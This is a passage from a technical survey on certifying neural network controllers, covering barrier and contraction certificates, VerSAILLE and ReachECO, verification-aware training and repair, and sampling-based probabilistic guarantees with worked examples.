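| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 | 4,608 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 2,146.8 | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

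Where both methods finished, linear bounds were more than 300 times faster. Part of that gain comes from using a graphics processor, though the team used an old model with 6 GB of memory. They did not compare their tool with earlier branch-and-bound tools, because those handle only ReLU networks and these certificates use tanh. The plant can affect running time far more than the network does. With layers of the same size, the slowest problem took over a thousand times as long as the fastest. The benchmarks are small, with two state variables in several and four in the cart-pole.

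A function that passes this test is called a control barrier function. It proves that a safe command exists in every state of the region, but not that the neural controller outputs one. To certify the controller, the engineer has to replace the maximum over $u$ with the network's own command. Otherwise the system needs a filter that corrects unsafe commands at run time. The condition also assumes that the command can change at every instant, but under sample-and-hold it stays fixed between samples.

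### Contraction metrics

A Lyapunov function is used to prove stability around a single equilibrium, but a drone that follows a changing path has no such equilibrium. Contraction analysis instead shows that any two runs move closer together. In the loop $x^+ = 0.5x + r_t$, where $r_t$ is a changing reference signal, the distance between two runs with the same $r_t$ halves at every step, whatever $r_t$ is. If one run is the planned path, the other converges to it.

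In most systems the ordinary distance does not shrink at every moment, so engineers look for a contraction metric, a matrix $M(x)$ that weights directions according to the state $x$ so that the weighted distance does shrink. Li and colleagues check that this distance shrinks in discrete time for every pair of nearby states, which doubles the number of inputs to the verifier.

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained two networks together, a controller and a metric, for a quadrotor with ten state variables. Each network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Training took 644 s, including 62 s to compile the code, and produced the certificate along with the networks. The certified region extends 10 m either way along each axis, with speeds up to 5 m/s and roll and pitch angles up to 22.5°. Distances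 between trajectories shrink slowly, halving about every seven seconds. The paper gives no timing for a competing method, so it is hard to judge whether the training is fast.

For the proof, bounding the contraction condition gives an interval for each of the 100 entries of a 10 × 10 matrix. Checking every combination of endpoints would require checking about $10^{30}$ matrices, but a theorem from 1994 reduces the number to 1,024.

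How the engineer writes the formula also affects how tight the bounds are. In a one-dimensional example, the usual form of the condition gave bounds of −5.75 and 1.5, which are too loose to prove contraction because the value must not be positive. An equivalent form that repeats variables less often gave −5 and 0, which proves it.

### VerSAILLE: reusing a proof about safe commands

For some systems, control engineers already know which commands are safe. VerSAILLE, the method that *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* introduces, uses this knowledge so that nobody has to train a certificate. It has four steps:

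1. **Prove a control envelope safe.** An envelope lists all permitted commands for each state without choosing between them. The engineer proves in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with differential equations, that any controller within the envelope is safe forever. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof, which also supplies an invariant.
2. **Derive a specification for the network.** A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that is true exactly when a command is permitted in a given state.
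3. **Verify the network.** An open-loop verifier shows that the network's command satisfies the formula in every state of the invariant.
4. **Inherit the guarantee.** Every run of the network is now also a run that the envelope permits, so the proof from step 1 applies to it.

In the cruise-control example, the lead car drives at constant speed. The invariant requires a gap of at least $c^2/(2B)$, so that full braking $B$ can remove the closing speed $c$ before the cars collide. A command is permitted if the gap will still be large enough one control period later and the cars cannot collide before then.

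Suppose $B = 8$ m/s², the control period is 0.1 s, the gap is 60 m and the closing speed is 30 m/s. If the ego car coasts, the gap shrinks to 57 m, and braking then takes 56.25 m, so the envelope permits coasting. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks to 56.99 m and braking takes 57.00 m, so the envelope forbids accelerating at that rate.

The proof covers the continuous motion between commands, unlike a discrete-time certificate. After retraining, the engineer only has to repeat step 3. Most open-loop tools can't do that step, because they accept only linear conditions and the formula contains terms such as $c^2$. N3V, a verifier written for this purpose, divides the problem into linear queries. When a query finds a possible violation, N3V identifies the surrounding region in which the network is linear, and an SMT solver checks the exact formula there.

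### What VerSAILLE proved and refuted

The developers trained two cruise controllers, one with two layers of 64 neurons and one with four. N3V took between 47 seconds and 5 minutes to analyse each, depending on the settings. It found that the larger network chose unsafe commands for about 3% of its inputs, and some of those commands led to crashes. After two rounds of retraining on these failures, only gaps below 0.08 (in the model's units) remained unproved, and an emergency brake can handle those.

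Verifying the retrained network took 124 s. The SMT solvers dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT did not finish within 12 hours. The developers also ran four closed-loop tools on 0.009% of the state space. NNV proved safety for 0.1 s of driving after 711 s of computation, and the other three returned "unknown". These tools do much better on the small starting set of the ARCH-COMP cruise benchmark, so the comparison mainly shows that they are unsuited to very large starting sets.

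The largest case study concerns eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, one for each previous advisory considered. Each network has 270 neurons. The developers assumed that the other aircraft flies level and took the envelope from earlier work on collision avoidance. N3V proved two networks safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six are unsafe, and listing all their counterexample regions took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network. In one case, the pilot is already climbing when the network reverses the advice, and six seconds later the aircraft almost collide.

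The previous advisory determines which network gives the next one, so the system can switch from a safe network to an unsafe one. The system as a whole is therefore not guaranteed to stay safe indefinitely. When the other aircraft climbs or descends, even the two safe networks have counterexamples.

In another study, a controller steered an airship in wind. It performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

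VerSAILLE's guarantee holds only for systems that fit the model in step 1. The cruise proof assumes that the lead car never brakes, so it does not cover the braking scenario in the ARCH-COMP benchmark. It also treats the network's arithmetic as exact, but extensions for finite precision address this limitation.

### Certificates that cover too little

A valid certificate may cover only a tiny range of starting states. For the quadrotor, the guarantee holds only if a tube around the planned path lies within the certified region. Harapanahalli and colleagues get their simplest bound on the starting error by dividing the region's narrowest dimension, the 0.39 rad allowed for roll and pitch, by $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$. Under this bound, a drone that should hover at the centre of the region must start less than 6 cm from the planned position, although the region extends 10 m either way. The bound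 is crude, so the true limit may be larger.

Engineers should check separately that the certified region contains every starting state. The region's volume can also be misleading, since a region half as wide as the operating domain in each of ten dimensions covers only 0.1% of the domain's volume.

In other cases, a run leaves the region where the conditions hold. Suppose that the next state is $(0.5x_1 + 5x_2,\ 0.5x_2)$ and $V = x_1^2 + 100x_2^2$, and that the verifier has shown that $V$ falls everywhere in the box from −1 to 1. From $(0, 1)$, the next state is $(5, 0.5)$. $V$ has dropped from 100 to 50, but the state is now far outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The requirement $g(x) \in B$ prevents this, but the highest level that satisfies it is $\rho = 2$, so the certified region covers only 13% of the box.

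The quadrotor's certificate has no such requirement, because contraction alone does not make a region invariant. In simulations, some runs left the certified region and came back, which is encouraging but is only test evidence.

Ignoring control limits can make an unsafe state look recoverable. The quadrotor's certificate places no bounds on the commands, so the network may command faster changes in thrust or angle than the motors can deliver. The VerSAILLE cruise study includes a braking limit, $B$, but sets it to 100. If the unit is m/s², that is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, and a car closing at 30 m/s would need only 4.5 m to brake instead of 56 m. The envelope's proof holds for other values because it keeps $B$ as a symbol, but the network passed its check only for $B = 100$. An engineer with a real car would have to repeat step 3 with realistic brakes, and a network trained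 with the stronger brakes would probably fail.

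## Training and repairing a controller so that it can be verified

When a proof fails for a controller that seems safe, an engineer can change the controller instead of the proof method. Ordinary training rewards good behaviour at individual states but does not account for how tightly a verifier can bound the network's outputs between those states. So controllers that perform equally well can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

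### One task, two training methods

The navigation benchmark in ARCH-COMP, in which a robot has 30 control periods to get round an obstacle to its goal, exists to measure this effect. Sasaki and colleagues compare two controllers of the same shape, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The first comes from standard reinforcement learning, which updates the weights using individual states. The second comes from set-based training, which treats each state as uncertain, represents it by a set, and updates the weights using the whole set. The proofs took these times in 2026, in seconds:

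| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 | 2.3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 | 22 |
| JuliaReach | not proved | 7.6 |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | no result reported | 33 |

CORA was about 180 times faster on the set-trained controller than on the standard one, which it could prove safe only by splitting repeatedly. CROWN-Reach was six times faster on the set-trained controller, for which it cut the starting set into 25 boxes, compared with 640 for the standard one.

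The comparison covers only one pair of networks, so chance differences between the two training runs may explain part of the gap. Both controllers meet the requirement, but Sasaki and colleagues do not report which one reaches the goal sooner or with less effort. Labelling a controller "robust" also does not guarantee that it meets its requirement. The competition's "more robust" double-pendulum controller violates its requirement, although that requirement is stricter than the one for the "less robust" controller.

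A small example shows how such differences can arise. In the loop $x^+ = x + u$, compare the controller $u = -0.5x$ with

$$u = -0.5x + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.01).$$

The two extra neurons add between 0 and 0.1 to the command, so both controllers bring the state to within about 0.2 of zero. But for $x$ between −1 and 1, linear bounds with the best possible slopes give a range of −4.95 to 5.05 for the extra terms, which is 100 times too wide. Splitting the interval at 0 and 0.01 removes the error. A trained network may contain dozens of such pairs, each needing splits in a different direction. Ordinary training does not discourage large weights that cancel, because their sum is correct at every training state.

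Other networks are hard to verify because they actually give very different commands in neighbouring states. The true reachable set may then spread, and tighter bounds cannot prevent that.

### Learning from the verifier's counterexamples

Counterexample-guided synthesis also retrains a controller on its failures, but a sound verifier finds them instead of a simulator. Li and colleagues list it as one of two ways to train a controller and its certificate together. It works as follows:

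1. Train the controller and certificate until the certificate's conditions hold at every state in the training set.
2. Ask the verifier to prove the conditions for the whole operating domain.
3. If the answer is "verified", stop.
4. If the answer is "falsified", add the counterexample to the training set and return to step 1. The verifier can often supply a whole batch.
5. If the answer is "unknown", there is nothing new to learn from. Allow the verifier more time, or train with a larger margin.

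We can use the loop from the previous section, with next state $(0.5x_1 + 5x_2,\ 0.5x_2)$, as an example. Suppose the certificate is $V = x_1^2 + p\,x_2^2$ and only $p$ has to be learned. The table shows three rounds, leaving aside the separate requirement that the next state stays in the box.

| Round | Proposed $p$ | Counterexample | $V$ before and after one step | What $p$ must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
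| 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 → 25.25 | $p > 33.3$ |
| 2 | 34 | (1, 0.3) | 4.06 → 4.77 | $p > 44.4$ |
| 3 | 45 | none: verified | | |

When the procedure stops with "verified", the conditions hold at every state in the domain, including those that training never visited. This guarantee comes entirely from the last verification, so it doesn't depend on the training being sound. Earlier rounds give no partial guarantee, however many states they fixed.

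The procedure may also run forever. In the example, suppose that in each round the learner raises $p$ just enough to satisfy the latest counterexample, and the verifier then returns a state slightly closer to the worst direction. Then $p$ approaches 44.4 but never exceeds it. Adding a margin, so that $p$ rises by at least 1 in each round, makes the procedure end after a few dozen rounds. With a neural network, a weight change that fixes one state can break the conditions elsewhere, so even a margin does not ensure that the procedure ends. It also cannot end if no valid certificate exists for that plant and network size.

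Recording the size and location of the violations helps to tell these cases apart. Violations that shrink but stay in the same place suggest that a larger margin would help. If large violations keep appearing in new places, the network may be too small or the requirement impossible.

### Putting the bound into the loss

Certified training does not wait for counterexamples. Suppose the certificate requires $F(x) \le 0$ throughout the domain, which the engineer has divided into boxes. For each box $i$, bound propagation computes an upper limit $\overline{F}_i$ on the violation, and training minimises

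$$L = L_{\text{task}} + w \sum_i \max(0, \overline{F}_i).$$

The first term measures performance, and $w$ sets the weight of the second. Software can differentiate through linear bound propagation, so each training step can adjust the network's weights to lower the bounds. If the second term reaches zero, the condition holds in every box and the proof is complete. This training lowers both the true violation and the verifier's overestimate of it.

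But a loose bound can lead training to the wrong controller. Let $x^+ = x + u$ with $u = -kx$ and $|x| \le 1$, and suppose training minimises a bound on $|x^+|$. A tool that treats $x$ and $u$ as independent gives the bound $1 + k$, so training lowers $k$ to zero, which switches the controller off. A tool that tracks the dependence of $u$ on $x$ gives $|1 - k|$, so training raises $k$ to 1, which brings the state to zero in one step.

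Harapanahalli and colleagues trained their quadrotor controller and contraction metric in this way. Their loss is

$$L = \max(0, \lambda) + \max(0, \hat{b} - 50).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a sound upper bound on the violation of the contraction condition, and $\hat{b}$ is a sound upper bound on the largest weight the metric gives to any direction. Both bounds hold for every state in a region.

Training on the full region from the start would be difficult, because bounds over large boxes are loose and the network's initial weights are random. The team therefore began with a region 1/100 as wide as the final one in each direction. Whenever the loss reached zero, they saved the weights and widened the region by another hundredth of its final width. They also divided each region into 100 parts along the roll and pitch angles to tighten the bounds. Training took 10,479 steps, an average of about 105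 per enlargement. If such a schedule stalls, the last saved weights are still certified for the smaller region, though its volume may be tiny in ten dimensions.

The reduction in performance is harder to establish. The quadrotor's training loss has no performance term, so it does not reward fast tracking or low effort beyond the required rate of contraction. Harapanahalli and colleagues do not compare the result with a controller trained for performance alone. Making the controller react more gently is often the easiest way to lower the bounds. In the loop above, a controller with $k = 0.5$ brings the state below 1% of its starting value in 7 steps, while one with $k = 0.3$ needs 13. An engineer can measure the reduction by training the same network with several values of $w$ and comparing the controllers on ordinary tasks.

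### Repairing only the part that fails

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a procedure that changes a controller only where a failed proof points to a problem, whereas the two methods described so far change weights that affect the controller everywhere. ReachECO is named after the engineering change orders that chip designers use to patch a finished circuit.

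ReachECO works only for controllers that divide the state space into finitely many boxes, called policy cells, and give one fixed command in each. Reachability analysis within a cell therefore has to bound only the plant's motion, not the network. The ReachECO paper uses Differentiable Weightless Controllers, which can be trained by gradient descent like other networks but run as a circuit of small lookup tables.

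The main difficulty is that the fatal command may come long before the violation. Imagine a car that approaches a stationary obstacle 28 m away at 20 m/s. It chooses a command every 0.5 s and can brake at 8 m/s², but its controller coasts. ReachECO would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The forward analysis finds gaps of 28, 18 and 8 m, and then a collision.
2. From 8 m, even full braking covers 9 m in the next half second. No command helps, so the search goes back one period and looks for two safe periods in a row.
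3. From 18 m, braking leaves 9 m and then 2 m. ReachECO changes these commands and resumes the forward analysis.
4. The analysis fails again, because the car is still moving at 12 m/s and needs 5 m in the next half second. The search goes back to the start.
5. From 28 m, immediate braking stops the car after 25 m. The forward analysis now succeeds.

The real procedure works with boxes of states and must find a safe continuation for every box that could follow. Two failures may require different commands in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one command per cell that meets all the requirements and stays close to the original. ReachECO can also record states from which it has shown a violation to be unavoidable, so that it doesn't search them again. Finally, it adds a small circuit that recognises the repaired cells and corrects the output there, with a correction of exactly zero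 elsewhere.

Kresse and colleagues prove that a controller returned by ReachECO is safe for the analysed number of steps, or forever if the reachable set stops growing. They also prove that the procedure always ends, with either a repaired controller or the answer "unknown". This assumes finitely many cells, commands and steps, and a solver that finds a solution whenever one exists. If ReachECO tries every possible command, it finds a repair whenever some controller with the same cells passes the same reachability analysis. Trying every command is usually too slow, so in practice "unknown" does not mean that no repair exists.

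### Results on three benchmarks

In the cruise-control test, the lead car drives at constant speed and the controlled car must not hit it. ReachECO repaired all five controllers, with proofs that hold for unlimited time, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The table compares ReachECO with other methods. "Danger known" means the method was given the full set of states from which a collision is unavoidable.

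| Method | Danger known | Time (s) | Proved safe | Commands changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | 2 | yes | 8.2 |
| Fine-tuning on counterexamples from BBReach | yes | 25 | yes | 96.9 |
| Fine-tuning on counterexamples from N3V | yes | 1,760 | yes | 47.8 |
| REASSURE patch, guided by N3V | yes | 88 | no | 1.2 |
| ReachECO | no | 19 | yes | 12.6 |
| Fine-tuning with STLGym | no | 47 | no | 41.4 |

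Counterexample-guided training can end with a proof, although nothing guarantees it. Both fine-tuning loops that used BBReach, a reachability method for controllers with cells, or N3V, the verifier from the VerSAILLE work, ended with one. These loops changed far more of the controller's behaviour than ReachECO did. REASSURE, which adds a local patch to a ReLU network, changed the least, but N3V cannot verify networks with such a patch. STLGym rewards the robustness value in simulation and uses no verifier. After 200,000 further training steps, none of its controllers avoided every collision in tests.

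The comparison is rough because the methods with N3V and STLGym used ReLU networks, and the network that REASSURE patched was safer to begin with. ReachECO's 19-second case was also easier because full braking was the only replacement allowed. With 11 possible commands, the search was infeasible over this range of gaps. Over a smaller range, the search with 11 commands took 163 s, or 29 s when ReachECO recorded unavoidable collisions during the search.

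The second test was Docking2D, the spacecraft problem that no ARCH-COMP tool has solved. Instead of verifying the competition's network, Kresse and colleagues trained three controllers with cells, which earned almost the same reward. They proved all three safe until docking, from a starting region larger than the competition's. The analysis covered more than 850 steps and took between 15 and 65 minutes per controller. One controller needed no repair and another needed changes in five cells. The third had failed in about a quarter of simulated runs from the starting region, and ReachECO repaired it by changing 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

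On Car2D, a modified version of the navigation task, the original controller was safe in all 1,000 simulated runs, but its proof failed at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 s, and the proof then succeeded. Simulated runs almost never enter some of these cells. The repair may have removed rare failures that the simulations missed, or it may only have compensated for loose enclosures.

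All three plants have few state variables, and the search takes much more computation when a violation occurs many steps after its cause. The proofs also depend on enclosures that the team derived separately for each benchmark, at first with the help of generative AI, and then checked. Anyone applying ReachECO to a new plant has to derive and check new enclosures.

### A gliding drone that resisted verification

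Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, tried to train a verifiable controller for a drone that was not designed as a benchmark. The drone is a few centimetres across and imitates the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. It steers by shifting its centre of mass every 0.5 s and should follow a straight path that descends at 45°.

The controller is tiny, with 11 hidden neurons and 77 weights and biases. It learned to imitate a conventional controller from 216 examples, 24 from each of nine simulated flights. To make it less sensitive to small input changes, the team used adversarial training:

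$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

For each example with state $x$ and correct command $y$, adversarial training uses a gradient search to look for the small change $\delta$ to $x$ that causes the largest error, then adjusts the network to reduce that error. The search can miss the worst change, so unlike certified training, this method does not by itself prove a bound on the error.

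It also requires all inputs to have similar ranges. The drone's pitch varies by 0.86 and its horizontal position by about 41, so a change of 0.1 covers 12% of the pitch range but 0.2% of the position range. The team rescaled the inputs for training, but CORA does not support rescaling, so they had to build it into the network as extra layers.

The ideal requirement was that, from any starting state, the drone eventually comes within a small distance of the path and stays there. No available tool could check this. CORA cannot handle unlimited time, and Marabou, an open-loop verifier, cannot handle differential equations. Kessler and colleagues therefore used Marabou to check the network's sensitivity and CORA to check the drone's behaviour over a limited flight time.

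The aerodynamic equations caused the most trouble. Their derivatives had more terms than MATLAB, in which CORA runs, could process. Even after simplifying the equations, the team found that the reachable sets grew exponentially within a few steps unless it divided the starting set into small pieces. The team concludes that its training methods improved performance and robustness but were "limited in scope and usefulness" because of the tools' limitations and the plant's complexity.

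### Which remedy to choose

Since no change to the network can simplify the plant, the engineer should first find out which of the two makes the proof fail. One way is to replace the network with a simple linear controller and repeat the reachability analysis. If the sets still blow up, the effort should go into the plant model, the set representation or a smaller starting set. If they stay narrow, the choice depends on what the verifier reports:

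- **Retrain on counterexamples** if the verifier finds real violations in many parts of the domain and runs fast enough to repeat dozens of times. The engineer should set a limit on the number of rounds in advance.
- **Train with bounds** if neither the verifier nor simulation finds a violation but the bounds on the network are too loose. This usually means training again from the start, so it suits an early stage of the design.
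- **Repair** if the violations are confined to a few regions and the behaviour elsewhere has already passed extensive tests. For a controller without cells, the engineer should check beforehand that the verifier accepts the patched network.
- **Change the architecture** if none of these works, or if the design is still open. A smaller network may be enough. A controller with cells avoids bounds on the network altogether, but its commands jump at cell boundaries and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The third docking controller has only four inputs and already has more than 300 million cells.

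A proof for the old controller does not carry over to the new one. Even after a local repair, a changed command can lead to states that the old controller never reached, so the engineer has to verify the closed loop again from the earliest step that the change affects.

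## Probabilistic guarantees from random samples

If a controller still cannot be formally verified after retraining and repair, an engineer can use random simulations to support the weaker claim that it fails with probability at most ε, with a risk of at most β that the sample was misleading. The engineer does not need the network's weights or the plant's equations, and the number of runs required does not grow with the number of neurons or state variables.

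### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a controller's true failure rate is above ε. Each independent run then passes with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and $N$ runs in a row all pass with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. An engineer who accepts a controller only after $N$ clean runs will therefore accept such a bad one with probability at most β, provided that

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta, \qquad\text{or}\qquad N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

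For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, this gives 13.816 / 0.01005 = 1,374.6, so 1,375 runs are enough.

| Failure rate to rule out (ε) | Clean runs, β = 0.05 | Clean runs, β = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 1,375 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 13,809 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 13.8 billion |

Certifying a very low failure rate is much harder than raising the confidence level. Making β 50,000 times smaller takes less than five times as many runs, but ruling out a failure rate above 10⁻⁹, the kind of figure regulators set for critical aircraft functions, takes about 3 billion runs without a failure even at 95% confidence. For the five-second cruise scenario, that is about 475 years of driving. A simulator that needs a millisecond per run could finish in five weeks, but its model of the car would have to be accurate enough to support a claim about one run in a billion.

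The rule allows no failures. An engineer who decides beforehand to allow one failure needs 473 runs instead of 299 for ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05. If run 200 fails, the engineer cannot restart the count, because a bad controller would eventually produce a long enough streak of successes by luck.

### Estimating the failure rate

Statistical model checking uses random runs to estimate the failure rate itself, with an interval that should contain the true value. Hoeffding's bound gives the number of runs needed to get within a distance $h$ of the true rate:

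$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2h^2}.$$

For $h$ = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound requires 72,544 runs, more than 50 times as many as the zero-failure rule. It requires more because it has to hold for every possible failure rate, including 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample.

When failures are rare, the Clopper-Pearson interval is much narrower than Hoeffding's because it uses the exact binomial distribution. If 2 of 2,000 runs fail, Hoeffding's bound only shows, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3.1%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.36%. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside Hoeffding's interval.

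Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, found that many tools rely on unsound methods, whose intervals miss the true value more often than the stated error rate. One such method is the textbook formula based on the normal distribution. After 100 runs without a failure, it gives an interval from 0 to 0 for the failure probability, as if the engineer had proved that the controller never fails.

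Stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough is also unsound, even with Clopper-Pearson intervals. The width depends on the estimate, so this rule tends to stop when the estimate happens to be extreme. Budde and colleagues describe a sound alternative that allocates part of β to a rough estimate, then uses that estimate to fix the number of further runs.

### Importance sampling for rare failures

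An error of 0.01 is too large to be useful if the failure rate is about one in a million. Suppose the cruise controller can cause a crash only if the lead car makes an emergency stop while the distance sensor drops out, and that each event independently has a probability of 1/1,000 per run. Direct simulation would need about a million runs, on average, for both to happen together once.

Importance sampling draws scenarios from a distribution $q$ that makes failures common, then corrects for this by weighting each failing run by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the scenario's probability under the distribution of interest. Suppose the controller fails only when two events occur together, which has probability $10^{-6}$. If the engineer samples each event independently with probability 1/2, both occur in about a quarter of the runs, and each of those runs has weight $10^{-6}/0.25 = 4 \times 10^{-6}$.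 If 240 of 1,000 runs fail, the estimated failure rate is $0.24 \times 4 \times 10^{-6} = 9.6 \times 10^{-7}$.

Hoeffding's bound also works for weighted results. With 1,000 runs and β = 10⁻⁶, the error is at most 0.085 times the largest weight a failing run can have. If only runs with both events can fail, the error is at most 3.4 × 10⁻⁷. But a run with neither event has a weight of almost 4, so the error could be as large as 0.34 unless the engineer can rule out failures in such runs. A reachability proof that the car is safe whenever at least one of the events is absent would justify the smaller bound.

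A badly chosen sampling distribution $q$ can hide failures. If the sensor drops out in 99% of the sampled runs, and only about five in 1,000 have neither a dropout nor the other event, the batch will probably miss an unusual failure that occurs without either. If one such failure does appear, it raises the estimated failure probability by 20 percentage points.

### The price of choosing the best design

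The zero-failure rule assumes that the engineer tests one controller. Suppose instead that the engineer tests 20 designs 299 times each, and that each design fails in exactly 1% of runs. Each design has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 64%. The usual correction is to divide β by the number of designs. Here, that lowers β from 0.05 to 0.0025 and raises the number of clean runs required per design from 299 to 597.

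Each design needs the same 298 extra runs whatever β is, because $N$ depends on the logarithm of β. Testing all 20 designs this way takes 11,940 runs. Choosing one design by any method and then testing only that one takes 299 fresh runs, but if it fails, the next candidate counts as a second attempt.

A controller that violates each of three requirements with probability at most 1% may violate at least one of them with probability up to 3%. In *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making*, Garatti, Manieri and colleagues (2026) obtain tighter bounds on this joint risk by analysing the individual risks together instead of bounding each separately.

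### The scenario approach

So far, the controller was fixed before the test runs began. The scenario approach uses the same samples to choose a design and to certify it. The engineer draws $N$ scenarios and finds the values of $d$ design parameters that minimise a cost while meeting the requirement in every sampled scenario. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, state the standard result for convex constraints. With confidence $1-\beta$, the chosen design violates the requirement in a new scenario with probability at most ε if

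$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right).$$

For example, an engineer might look for the smallest box that contains the final values of five quantities in every sampled run. The box has ten sides, so $d = 10$. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 200 × 23.816, or 4,764 runs. It simplifies a sharper condition, the binomial bound:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

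This needs only about 3,260 runs for the same box. With $d = 1$, it becomes the zero-failure rule, so an engineer who records the smallest safety margin in 1,375 runs can claim that a new run will have a smaller margin with probability at most 1%.

A constraint is convex if every mixture of two acceptable parameter settings is also acceptable. With convex constraints, at most $d$ of the samples determine the best design, and deleting the others would not change it. For the box, the determining samples are the runs that touch its sides. A new run is no more likely than any earlier one to be among them, so on average it falls outside the box with probability at most $d/(N+1)$, which is 0.2% for 4,764 runs. The gap between 0.2% and 1% allows for unlucky samples.

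Without convexity, every sample may influence the design. For example, a set made by enclosing each observed final state in its own tiny ball contains every sample but the final states of almost no new runs. A network with enough weights can fit its training scenarios in much the same way.

The theorem does not apply to a network's full set of weights, because the closed loop's behaviour is not convex in them. The weights multiply each other from layer to layer, and the plant adds its own nonlinearity. Even if the formula applied, it would require more than 360,000 runs for the small cruise network, which has about 1,800 weights and biases.

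Theory for nonconvex problems exists but is hard to use, as Berger and Jungers (2025) explain in *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*. One approach counts, after the optimisation, how many samples affected the solution. Computing this count can take time exponential in $N$, and the resulting bound is still conservative.

Smith and colleagues apply scenario methods to a learned policy for a racing drone with 12 state variables. While the drone flies, their software samples batches of starting states from a ball and shrinks the ball whenever one leads to failure, until a whole batch passes. They treat the last batch as a fresh test of a fixed ball and leave certifying the full procedure to future work. The selection effect arises here too, since each new batch gives an unsafe ball another chance to pass by luck. Dividing β by the maximum number of batches would account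 for this.

### Holdout tests and Pick-to-Learn

A holdout test avoids the convexity condition by separating design from certification. The engineer trains the network by any method, freezes it, and applies the zero-failure rule or a binomial interval to runs not used in training. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) recommends holdout testing for tight bounds with few assumptions. More complicated methods are rarely needed if samples come from a fast simulator. If each sample is a real flight, however, setting some aside leaves less data for training.

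Pick-to-Learn uses all the data for both purposes. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, wrap it around any training algorithm:

1. Start with an initial controller and an empty training set $T$.
2. Test the controller on all samples outside $T$.
3. If all of them pass, stop.
4. Otherwise, move the worst failure into $T$, retrain on $T$ and return to step 2.

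This resembles counterexample-guided training, with a fixed list of samples in place of a verifier. The guarantee is stronger when fewer samples end up in $T$. The final controller depends only on those samples and passes all the others, so the others serve as a test set. The test is not quite fair because the algorithm selected which samples to leave out, and the bound includes a penalty for that.

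With 2,000 samples and β = 10⁻⁶, for instance, Pick-to-Learn bounds the failure rate at about 2% if training needed ten samples. Holding out 1,000 of the samples for testing and seeing no failures among them gives a bound of 1.4%. Pick-to-Learn does not always give the tighter bound, but it can choose its training examples from the entire dataset.

Paccagnan and colleagues compared Pick-to-Learn, a holdout test and conformal prediction on an oscillator without a controller. Each method used 2,000 final states to construct a region that should contain future ones. With the bound on the miss probability matched at about 3.4%, a typical region had an area of 0.36 with Pick-to-Learn and 0.41 with either of the other two. The comparison slightly favoured the other two, because the researchers tried nine ways of splitting the data for them and kept the best. For conformal prediction, this selection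 lowered the overall confidence from 99% to 91%.

### Certificates from bounds and from samples

Another way round the convexity problem is to optimise only the network's last layer. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) does this for certificates of systems with random noise. The certificate is a function $V$ that is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state and is at least $M$ at every unsafe state. At states that are neither unsafe nor in the goal, its expected value must fall over time. A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 or below and falls on average has at most a $1/M$ chance of ever reaching $M$, so the system reaches its goal safely with probability at least $1 - 1/M$, which is 95% when $M = 20$.

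$V$ is trained in two ways. One is the certified training described earlier, which bounds the violation in every cell of the state space. The other first trains the whole network by ordinary methods, then draws random states and adjusts only the last layer and $M$. Both the output of $V$ and the derivatives in the conditions are linear in the last layer's weights, so this adjustment is a linear program, which is convex. If the earlier layers could change too, the theorem would no longer apply.

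For a family of noisy test systems with different numbers of state variables, the times in seconds were:

| State variables | Bounds on cells | Cells | A million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 607 | 92 |
| 3 | 640 | 7,319 | 93 |
| 4 | 4,241 | 61,228 | 31 |
| 5 | 114,282 | 342,208 | 31 |
| 10 | not attempted | – | 94 |

The two methods ran on different processors, but this cannot explain the trend. With five variables, training with bounds took almost 32 hours and sampling took half a minute. Without the last-layer step, at least one sample violated a condition in every case study.

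Training with bounds also produced controllers and their certificates for four systems. The most demanding was a three-variable model of the XV-15, a tilt-rotor aircraft, moving from near-hover to forward flight. Producing its controller and certificate took 23 hours. The certificate guarantees a 95% chance of success, and every simulated run succeeded.

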